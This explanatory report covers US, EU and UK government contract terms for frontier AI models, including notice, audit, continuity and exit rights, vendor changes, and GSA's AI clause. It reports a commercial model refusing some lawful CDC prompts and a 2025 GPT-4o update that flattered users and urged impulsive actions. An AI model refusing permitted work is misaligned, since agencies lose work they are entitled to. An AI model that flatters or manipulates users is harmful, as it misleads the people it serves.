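# Continuity, audit and exit rights in government contracts for frontier AI models

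## How governments buy frontier models and what vendors can change

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies, the vendors, develop these models, and governments mostly rent them. An agency sends text or images to a computer that someone else runs and receives an answer. The vendor can alter what runs on that computer, change the price or withdraw the model, usually on a schedule it sets for all its customers. An agency keeps control over work that depends on such a model mainly through contract terms on continuity, audit and exit.

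A hypothetical benefits agency receives 20,000 disability claims a week, many of them scanned forms with handwritten notes from doctors. A contractor has built it a sorting system around a vendor's model, which reads each claim and sends it to one of four queues: pay, ask for a missing document, pass to a caseworker, or check for fraud. Most of the staff who used to do this sorting have moved to other work.

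If the model starts sending more of the handwritten claims to the fraud queue when the agency has changed nothing, the agency needs to know that something changed. It also needs the old version for comparison and records good enough to identify the people whose claims were misrouted. During an outage, it needs a second model or enough trained staff to keep processing claims. If the vendor withdraws the model permanently, the agency needs time to choose and test a successor, and its own instructions, test cases and past results in a form that another company can use.

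Four kinds of contract rights address these needs. A notice right requires the supplier to tell the agency about a change, ideally before it happens. An audit right lets the agency, or someone acting for it, test the system and inspect its logs and documents. A continuity right keeps the service running, or the old model available, through a change, an outage or a dispute. An exit right lets the agency take its data and leave, with help moving, at a cost it can afford.

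### The layers of a deployed system

What the benefits agency calls "the model" is a stack of separate parts, and different companies may control them.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it | Would the agency see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that turn a claim into a choice of queue | The vendor, by substituting a new model | Yes, if it asks for a fixed version by name; otherwise perhaps only in the results |
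| System instructions | Standing text that precedes every claim, such as the definition of each queue | Whoever wrote it: the agency, its contractor, or the vendor of a ready-made chat product | Its own, yes; anyone else's only if they disclose it |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that flag or block some requests and answers | The vendor or the cloud provider | Often only as new refusals |
| Routing | Software that picks which model or which machines handle a claim | The vendor, the cloud provider or the contractor | Rarely |
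| Tools | Connections to search, files or agency databases | Whoever runs the tool | If the tool breaks, yes; if it merely returns different material, perhaps not |
| Price and rate limits | The cost of each claim and how many can go through at once | The vendor or reseller, within the contract | Yes, on the bill or as rejected requests |

A vendor can update much of the system around a model without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, the weights and configuration behind a given model name never change. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next word from the likely candidates) can change, and updates to them occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Anthropic advises developers who notice odd results from a previously stable model to suspect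 such an update first.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a more significant case. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. Three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The bug was in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into numbers a model can process. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. At the benefits agency, the same scanned claim might have gone to one queue before the fix and another after it. The fix was an improvement, and OpenAI announced it, but the agency would still have had to retest and decide what to do about the claims it had already sorted.

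Filters can differ between editions of one vendor's model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, describes two editions of Claude. The commercial edition has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene in real time. Claude Gov, the edition for national security agencies, has a safeguard that only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial edition, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to open the model to the agency's work. An agency that buys the commercial edition can therefore meet refusals that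 have nothing to do with its contract or mission.

Vendors can also add new controls when they release a new model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring that checks the model's work on longer tasks in the background and can stop a conversation for review. Such a stop could halt an agency's work on a queue of claims.

Changes to prices and limits are the easiest vendor changes to see, but bills can still be hard to predict. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, and on October 6 it replaced its five usage tiers, which set customers' monthly limits, with three. Vendors increasingly charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner finds these costs hard to forecast because vendors do not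 make clear how they count and bill tokens.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that a customer can request by name. An alias is a model name that the vendor can redirect to a newer version without the customer doing anything. In the benefits agency's system, one line of the contractor's code probably determines which is used.

For its older models, Anthropic offers both snapshots, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the latest snapshot of that version. Anthropic's *Models overview*, an earlier guide, said that aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week, and recommended specific versions for production systems. OpenAI's chat-latest alias follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI repointed it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, and each time recommended other models for production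 use.

Starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic dropped the date from its model names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. A contract that required only "a dated version" would fit these models badly. It would be better to require a version whose weights and configuration the vendor commits not to change.

Anthropic also states that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform that offers them. This helps an agency that tests on one cloud and deploys on another, although the filters and routing around the weights may still differ. The vendor stops serving a snapshot after its retirement date.

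### Three ways of hosting a model

In the simplest arrangement, the government uses the model through the vendor's own service. Anthropic's product page *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists one such service, Claude for Government, alongside versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. A vendor can change the system running on its own service without anyone else's involvement, because it controls every layer except the instructions and tools that the customer supplies. A promise about model snapshots restricts only changes to the weights.

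A government region is a part of a commercial cloud reserved for public-sector customers, where the cloud provider is an intermediary between the model vendor and the agency. In Azure Government, Microsoft's government region, Microsoft manages upgrades to OpenAI's models, and the customer chooses one of three policies for each standard deployment: upgrade as soon as a new version becomes the default, upgrade only when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. If a customer refuses automatic upgrades, its deployment keeps the current version until that version is retired, and then stops working.

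So the vendor cannot quietly swap the weights by itself, but the vendor and the cloud provider can together replace or retire the model. The agency's protection depends partly on which option its contractor selected. Microsoft gives a stronger assurance of stability than Anthropic does. Once a model is generally available in Azure Government, its weights and programming interface stay fixed, and security patches do not affect its outputs. The assurance does not cover content filters.

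The third arrangement is a copy of the model inside a classified or agency network. The best evidence on how this works comes from the Anthropic lawsuit, because the government had argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for this. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that after it hands the model over to the department or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the copy or see what users type. The deployed model is static, so changing it means training a new model and replacing the old one completely. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

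Anthropic cannot by itself change a model running on defense systems, but another vendor's arrangement could differ. Even with its own copy, the agency still depends on the vendor for the next model. Anthropic's limits on military use also remained in the contract, though the company had no technical way to enforce them.

### Buying routes

The buying route determines which company has contractual obligations to the agency. If the agency signs directly with the vendor, the contract binds the same company that makes any changes.

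Many American orders go through a schedule contract or a reseller instead. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts that agencies use to order at agreed prices. GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to it in August 2025 (GSA, 2025). The seller of record may be a distributor such as Carahsoft, whose pages list offers from all three vendors, according to FedScoop. A distributor can pass on notice that a model will be retired, but it cannot postpone the retirement.

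An agency with a cloud account can also add a model through the cloud provider's marketplace and pay for it on the same bill. The provider's terms then apply along with the vendor's.

The benefits agency bought through an integrator, a contractor that sells a product or service built on another company's model. This route leaves the widest gap between what the contractor is responsible for and what it controls. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the law firm Burr & Forman pointed out that GSA's draft, since replaced, made the contractor answer for the model provider's compliance even where the contractor had no control over the model. The firm also noted that some products select a model automatically for each response. If the benefits agency's system worked that way, the contractor might struggle to establish which model had sorted a particular claim.

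The Defense Department can also use prototype agreements, which pay for trials of new technology outside most ordinary procurement rules. Vendors and the department can therefore negotiate more of the terms, including those on notice and exit. In July 2025 the department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI tools to support national security missions, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). Anthropic's award was a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

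However it buys a model, an agency needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's formal decision that a system is secure enough to use. FedRAMP, the government's program for assessing and authorizing cloud services, lets agencies share much of the work behind that decision. GSA also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models from several vendors. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that GSA handles acquisition and testing and spares agencies months of authorization work. Since September 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee for USAi plus the cost of what they use.

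### The scale of government use

Most civilian agencies get frontier models through OneGov, the program in which GSA negotiates one offer for the whole government. GSA said in September 2026 that OneGov's AI agreements had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That figure counts everyone who may use the tools, whether or not they do. GSA's purchasing page *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the agency's new label for AI) was last updated on November 25, 2026. It lists a 50 percent discount on OpenAI's tokens until December 2028 and a 40 percent discount on Anthropic's until January 2029. Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge less than a dollar per agency, under offers that expire in February or March 2027.

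The Defense Department's platform for commercial models, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three products are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. Claude is missing because of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

James Mazol, a senior research official at the department, said in September that 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. By his count, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. These figures come from *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher user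 count from another official the same week. A weekly count should not exceed a running total, so both are better treated as rough estimates. By April, personnel had also built 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with a model's help. Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

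## Which contract terms govern a model purchase

A vendor's standard terms of service usually let it change a model, retire it, or cut off a customer who breaks its usage policy. When a federal agency buys the model, those terms are only one of the contract's documents, and procurement rules determine which document takes precedence if they conflict. GSA's ordinary clause for commercial purchases overrides some vendor terms. A newer clause, in force since October 19, 2026, specifically covers large language models, which include most frontier models.

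### Where the vendor's terms rank

GSA's buyers follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases, and GSA's own supplement to it, the GSAR. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memorandum to GSA's contracting offices, set out the July wording of the standard commercial clause, GSAR 552.212-4. It ranks the parts of a contract in this order:

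1. The schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying.
2. Certain protective paragraphs on disputes, payment and supplier terms that the government will not accept.
3. Addenda to the contract, including the vendor's commercial terms as those paragraphs amend them.
4. Everything else, ending with the specification.

The specification, where an agency describes what it needs, comes last in the order of precedence. If the benefits agency wrote "no change of model without 60 days' notice" only there, a vendor term allowing changes at any time would prevail. The same sentence in the schedule of supplies and services would override the vendor's term.

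Some of the protective paragraphs directly change the vendor's agreement. The vendor may not unilaterally suspend or end the government's rights except as the contract allows. If it believes the agency has broken the agreement, it must keep performing while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute. After the award, the vendor can revise its terms unilaterally only if the revision is not material. Both sides must agree to any revision that raises prices, lowers the overall level of service or alters the government's rights. A government employee who clicks "I agree" on a web page does not commit the government to cover the vendor's losses.

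These protections fit AI models imperfectly. They restrict changes to the terms, but a vendor can replace a model without changing the terms if the original ones already allow it. They also apply to agreements that treat the agency as the end user, so the standard clause does not change the separate, private agreement between a vendor and an integrator that reaches a model through its own account.

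### What OMB requires of agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, has issued three memoranda that shape AI purchases, two of them in April 2025. One of those two, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims for important federal benefits is high-impact. An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards, train its operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. If the system cannot meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless it has a waiver.

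An agency can do little of this without its supplier's cooperation, so M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, sets requirements for the contract. It covers contracts solicited from about October 2025 onward, and older contracts once the agency renews or extends them. Agencies must settle who owns what and bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent. They must also seek protection against lock-in, such as portable data and transparent pricing, and secure the ability to test and monitor the system throughout the contract. OMB leaves most of the wording to the agencies.

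M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, followed in December 2025. It implements a July 2025 executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts must make compliance a material condition. Agencies must also obtain documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's design and limits. Beyond the executive order's purpose, the acceptable use policy lets an agency check before signing what kinds of work the vendor forbids.

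None of the three memoranda requires a vendor to keep a model available for a minimum period. M-25-21 and M-25-22 also exclude national security systems, so they do not cover much of the military's most sensitive AI use.

### How the GSA clause changed

GSA tried to turn these demands into one reusable clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency first planned to add it to schedule contracts through a periodic update called Refresh 31. On March 19, after requests from industry, GSA removed the clause from that update and extended the comment period to April 3. It published a second draft on June 17, and the accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3. The final text appeared in late September.

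The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained two provisions aimed at vendors' usage policies. The first would have given agencies an "irrevocable", royalty-free license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The second would have barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or the model provider's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

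That qualification would have required a contractor to deal with a filter or standing instruction that blocked lawful work, but not with a refusal the model had learned in training. An agency looking only at the refused request would often be unable to tell whether the refusal came from a filter, an instruction or training.

Making the license "irrevocable" would have added less protection than the term might suggest, because the license lasted only as long as the contract and the standard commercial clause already keeps a supplier from suspending the government's rights on its own. The license also would not have kept a particular model running, since the same draft allowed the contractor to discontinue a model after offering its successor for evaluation. The grant for any lawful purpose was the larger change because it would have removed the vendor's say over which lawful tasks the government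 could give the model.

Burr & Forman connected the draft to the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which had demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The government had recently ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. From the government's side, the law already limits what an agency may do, and a company's usage policy adds restrictions that no legislature passed and that the company can rewrite. Those restrictions can also obstruct ordinary civilian work, as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did.

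Vendors saw their safety policies as a way to keep models out of work they consider dangerous or that the models do badly. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* listed the override of vendor safety policies among the provisions with the greatest potential impact. Resellers were worried because the March draft would have held them responsible for filters they could not switch off.

The draft let the parties negotiate changes to the license and to the terms on privacy, portability and model changes when an agency placed an order. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* advised contractors to do so, and described the draft as a departure from roughly a decade in which GSA had tried to match commercial software terms. The right to negotiate is more useful to a large vendor than to a small reseller.

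In the June draft, GSA eased the terms for contractors. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower license and its protection of contractors' intellectual property. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted other concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance for the contractor to fix a problem before the government terminates the contract for cause. GSA also changed the clause's title from one about safeguarding AI systems to one about safeguarding the data within them.

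| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI capabilities in general | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Permitted use | A license for any lawful government purpose | No such grant |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | No ban |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Foreign-control requirements, which contractors need not pass down for some open models |
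| Content | Truthfulness and political neutrality, as "unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for their compliance | Contractor must vet them with "best efforts" and pass the clause to those that handle government data |

Because the license and the refusal ban are gone, a vendor's usage policy no longer conflicts with the clause merely by forbidding something lawful. The policy can stay in the contract at its usual rank. An agency that expects refusals to interfere with its work therefore has to negotiate exceptions, and it has the most leverage before it signs.

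GSA also shortened the language on political neutrality. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change, calling the old requirement unworkable both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA could not remove the neutrality requirement entirely because the executive order still binds agencies, and contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. The government also kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means.

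### What the final clause reaches

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agent or a similar product in which the model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause is "self-deleting" in some cases, meaning that it drops out of the contract without an amendment. For example, this happens when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems, or when a product has language-model features that the government does not require, open or use to process its data.

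The clause clearly covers the benefits agency's sorting system. It exempts the contractor's staff's use of a chatbot to plan their own meetings, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. An office suite with an AI assistant is harder to classify in advance. The final text expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so an assistant that nobody needed or used at the time of purchase could trigger the clause once employees started pasting claims into it.

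Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting company policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. In the March draft, GSA meant to achieve this by treating the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which put it at the top of the standard ranking and well above the vendor's terms. For instance, the clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about certain harmful changes to a model, so a vendor term that disclaimed any duty to give notice would not excuse the contractor. The vendor's terms still apply to subjects the clause doesn't cover, such as how many requests a customer can send per minute.

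GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from the published rules for a whole category of contracts, and has not yet made it a formal regulation. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to start by October 19. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. GSA can change the clause faster than it could change a codified rule, so an agency planning a five-year system cannot assume that next year's contracts will contain the same terms.

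The clause does not automatically apply to existing contracts. Under the conventions Koses set out, changes to the GSAR apply to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. A contracting officer may add them to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something of value in return for the new obligations. If the benefits agency signed its contract in May 2026, its contracting officer would have to decide whether the clause was worth what the agency would have to give in return.

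Schedule contracts are the most likely to change in bulk, because they can run for up to 20 years and GSA updates them together. GSA planned to include the clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, 2026. It usually follows such an update with a mass modification, in which it asks existing contract holders to accept the new terms. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA also intended the clause for its other government-wide contracts, including OASIS+, a large program for buying professional services.

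### Flow-down to a vendor that the integrator does not control

A flow-down is a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The June draft assigned this duty by role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that it covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including companies with no government contract.

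Suppose the benefits agency's contractor signs a new contract containing the final clause. The contractor's software sends each claim to the vendor's servers, under standard online terms that the contractor accepted with a click. The vendor operates the model and handles government data, so it counts as a subcontractor even though it never dealt with the agency. The contractor must pass the clause on to the vendor and document compliance, for example with a written attestation from the vendor and records of the contractor's own checks. If the contractor learns of a material violation, it must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours.

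The AI vendor can refuse the clause. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses its AI vendor's model under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. Such a company could look for a government edition whose terms already include the clause, or buy the same model through a cloud provider willing to accept it. Otherwise, it would have to rebuild the product on another model or give up the sale.

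Industry disagreed about who should carry these duties. BSA, a trade group for software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop language models. It argued that other service providers probably could not comply without building custom systems for the government. Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes models, argued nearly the opposite. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," one of its executives wrote. PSC called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

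GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. According to Will, the duty now applies to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and must keep records, and it remains responsible for implementing the clause. GSA said it revised the text to clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. Making and documenting this effort is easier than guaranteeing another company's conduct, but the final wording gives a small main contractor no new leverage over a large vendor.

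Tying the duties to data protects claimants' records better than it protects continuity. Suppose the sorting system runs on a cloud provider's copy of the model, and the vendor never receives a claim. The cloud provider must accept the clause because it handles the data. The vendor apparently does not count as a subcontractor, although it decides when to retire the model and what replaces it. The agency would then depend on the cloud provider's promises and on whatever terms it had negotiated with the vendor.

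The GSA clause treats open models differently depending on what is released with them. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected that the June draft might exclude open-source AI. The final text does not require contractors to pass the foreign-control requirements down for fully open models, which are released with their code, training data and weights, or for other open-source components. The exception does not cover models released with only their weights, which matters to any agency that hopes to use one as a backup.

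### Defense contracts and "any lawful use"

Under the Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, effective February 1, 2026, the department's contracting officers use a separate set of revised provisions for buying information technology. The GSA clause does not govern the department's direct contracts or its prototype agreements with AI vendors, but it could still apply to a military office that ordered a model through a GSA contract.

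In a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (a name the Department of Defense also uses), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GSA later gave up the "any lawful use" idea but the department kept it, so a civilian agency and a military command could buy the same model under opposite rules about whose policy limits its use.

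The "any lawful use" term sets the purposes for which the government may use a model, but it does not by itself require the vendor to announce changes or keep an old version available. Hegseth's memorandum encourages faster replacement by setting a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release. A unit that has spent months testing one version would need separate contract language to keep using it.

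### European and British practice

In the European Union, the closest counterpart to the GSA clause is a set of voluntary model contractual clauses for AI. The Public Buyers Community, a European Commission network for procurement officials, published an update in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for the rest. A system that helped a public authority assess claims for disability benefits would probably call for the full version.

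That version turns many of the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, into promises from the supplier to the buyer. It is therefore more detailed than the GSA clause on how a supplier should build and document a system. But the model clauses are an annex, and they leave payment, liability and most intellectual property questions to the main contract. A buyer who wants a model to stay available for two years has to add a term requiring it.

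British guidance leaves still more to the individual buyer. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells officials to involve procurement specialists from the start of a project. Procurement Policy Note 017 (2025) focuses on disclosure and supplies questions buyers can ask about a bidder's use of AI. The *Guidelines for AI Procurement* (2020) warn against lock-in and advise buyers to plan for the whole life of a system. None of these documents ranks a vendor's terms below the government's, so which terms prevail depends on the framework agreement or contract the buyer uses. A British benefits agency that wanted a promise against unannounced model changes would have to negotiate one.

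## Notice when a model's behavior changes

A contract term on unannounced changes must specify what counts as a change, who judges whether it matters, when the reporting period starts, what the notice must contain and what the agency can do in response. American agencies can start from the GSA clause, which requires a contractor to report a harmful material change within seven calendar days of identifying it.

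### The seven-day rule

Will reports that, under the final wording, a material change triggers the duty if it makes the model's outputs materially more biased, weakens its guardrails or other limits on its behavior, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. Because the wording describes effects, a change to any layer of the system can trigger the duty, including an edited instruction, a new router or new weights.

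The duty covers only changes for the worse. If a vendor tightens its filters, no guardrail has weakened, so an agency that gets more refusals has to argue that the model now performs worse. Some disruptive changes are not clearly worse. Suppose the benefits agency's model starts sending borderline claims to caseworkers instead of asking claimants for a missing document. Its accuracy may be the same, but the caseworkers' backlog will grow.

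The seven-day deadline runs from the day the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after the change went live. The deadline therefore gives no advance warning, as the technology writer Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a commentary on the clause.

Suppose a system handles 4,000 cases every day, and a change goes live on day 0. The vendor identifies the harmful effect on day 20 and meets its deadline by reporting it on day 27, the last day allowed. By then the altered system has handled 108,000 cases. If the change misdirected 2 percent of them, 2,160 people need a corrected decision.

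Shortening the reporting period would help the agency much less than detecting the change sooner. In this example, the model handled 80,000 cases before the vendor identified the change and another 28,000 before the vendor had to report it. A 72-hour deadline would reduce the total from 108,000 to 92,000. This is a reason for the agency to run its own tests as well.

A contractor that never checks its service will identify very few faults. GSA tried to address this in the March draft by requiring regular evaluation of the system's outputs against verified facts. But the draft excluded outputs produced for the government, so a diligent contractor could still have missed a fault that appeared only with scanned disability claims.

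An integrator adds another delay. If the vendor discovers a problem on day 20 and tells its customers on day 40, the integrator may have nothing to report until day 40. A flow-down clause can also bind the vendor if the vendor handles government data, but the agency may have no direct contact with the people who found the problem.

The companies and the government could also disagree about what "identifying" means. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), the trade group asked that a different period, the 72 hours for reporting violations of the clause, start at a confirmed determination, not when a company first detects an anomaly or opens an investigation. If contractors read the seven-day rule the same way, an investigation lasting several weeks would delay the notice by that long.

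BSA has a point, because many anomalies turn out to be nothing. But the agency most needs to review its own cases during the weeks of investigation. A preliminary notice, marked as unconfirmed, would let the agency hold back the riskiest decisions while the vendor works out the cause. The agency can also report bad results to the contractor in writing. The contractor could still dispute the cause, but would struggle to argue later that it knew of no problem.

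### Who decides that a change is material

The contractor is the first to decide whether a change requires notice, because it or its vendor is often the only party that knows the change took place. It has a reason to decide that notice isn't required, since giving notice amounts to admitting that the product got worse. The government can dispute that decision only if it learns of the change some other way.

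GSA's March draft did not define which changes were material, and BSA was still asking for a definition in July. Under the one BSA proposed for advance notices, contractors would have to report only changes that adversely affect security, the handling of government data or "relied-upon functionality", and not routine feature updates, performance improvements or commercially available configuration changes.

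"Relied-upon functionality" is a useful idea, but a vendor with millions of customers does not know what each of them relies on. The exclusion for performance improvements is riskier. Suppose 80 percent of the benefits agency's claims are typed and 20 percent are handwritten. A new version of the model raises accuracy on typed claims from 96 to 98 percent but lowers it on handwritten claims from 90 to 84 percent, so overall accuracy rises from 94.8 to 95.2 percent. The vendor would reasonably call this an improvement, even though the error rate for people with handwritten claims has risen from 10 to 16 percent.

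Bias is even harder to judge, because the word can refer to such gaps between groups of people or to a political slant. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the clause's vague phrase about ideological content. She told Will that she supports testing for bias but wants requirements that contractors and the reasonably educated public can understand. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the clause's language on accuracy and objectivity still left officials some room to coerce a vendor. A contractor worried about this might report too much. It might also change its model to suit the current administration and consider the result less biased.

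An agency can avoid much of the argument over whether a change is material by writing a numerical threshold into its order. The benefits agency might call a change material if it moves more than 1 percent of an agreed set of past claims to a different queue. It could set a separate limit for handwritten claims, so that worse results on those aren't masked by better results on others. Both limits would be safest in the schedule of supplies and services, which takes precedence over the vendor's terms.

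For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A regulator can apply this test by comparing the change with a documented plan, without having to settle how much worse the outputs have become. But the definition would not cover a planned update that harms a particular buyer's work.

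### What the notice must say and what the agency can do

According to Zava, a notice under the final clause must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the negative impacts found. The description of the evaluation may be the most useful part. If the vendor tested the new version only on English-language questions and code, the benefits agency knows that the vendor hasn't tested it on scanned forms.

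The list does not expressly include the date and time when the change went live, the model names and cloud regions affected, or whether the previous version is still available. Without the date and time, the agency cannot work out which claims to review. An agency can ask for all of these details in its order, and providing them adds little work for the contractor, which needs the same information for its own investigation.

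After a notice, the government may suspend its use of the model. The June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with the performance issues. The final clause allows it at any time, so the agency does not have to prove a fault first. Suspension protects people from further bad decisions, but it does not restore the earlier version. If the benefits agency switched off its sorting system, 20,000 claims a week would go to staff who have mostly moved to other work.

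An agency in that position will usually prefer a repair to a suspension. PilieroMazza, a law firm, noted that the June draft required the government to disclose enough information for the contractor to fix an alleged problem. This requirement is reasonable, but meeting it takes time because the agency may have to remove medical details from its examples before sharing them. Many agencies would benefit more from a right to return to the previous version within a day or two, while that version still exists, than from the right to suspend.

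### Advance notice in the drafts

The March draft would have required the contractor to give 30 days' notice before two kinds of change. The first was a planned material change to its disclosures about the AI systems it used, including whether anyone had modified them to comply with foreign or commercial rules. The second was adding a company to the chain of AI providers or materially changing one already in it. So an agency would have heard about a new model or a new host, but not necessarily about an adjusted filter on the existing model.

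The June draft went further. According to BSA, it would have required contractors to give written notice at least 30 days before any planned material change affecting services under the contract. PilieroMazza said the events requiring notice included model updates, provider substitutions, changes in FedRAMP status, and reduced safety or increased bias.

It is less clear how much of this GSA kept. Will and Zava both describe the seven-day rule in the final clause, but neither mentions a general 30-day notice of planned changes. Zava reports that GSA kept a period for evaluating a successor before the contractor replaces a model, subject to "reasonable efforts". In practice, this period gives some warning of the largest changes. An agency that wants notice before other changes should write that requirement into its order.

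### Changes that vendors have made

Vendors have already made many changes of the kind these rules address. Most of the best-documented ones came before the GSA clause took effect, and several affected consumer products, so the clause did not govern them. They can still help test the clause if the reader assumes that an agency was relying on the product under a contract that included it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

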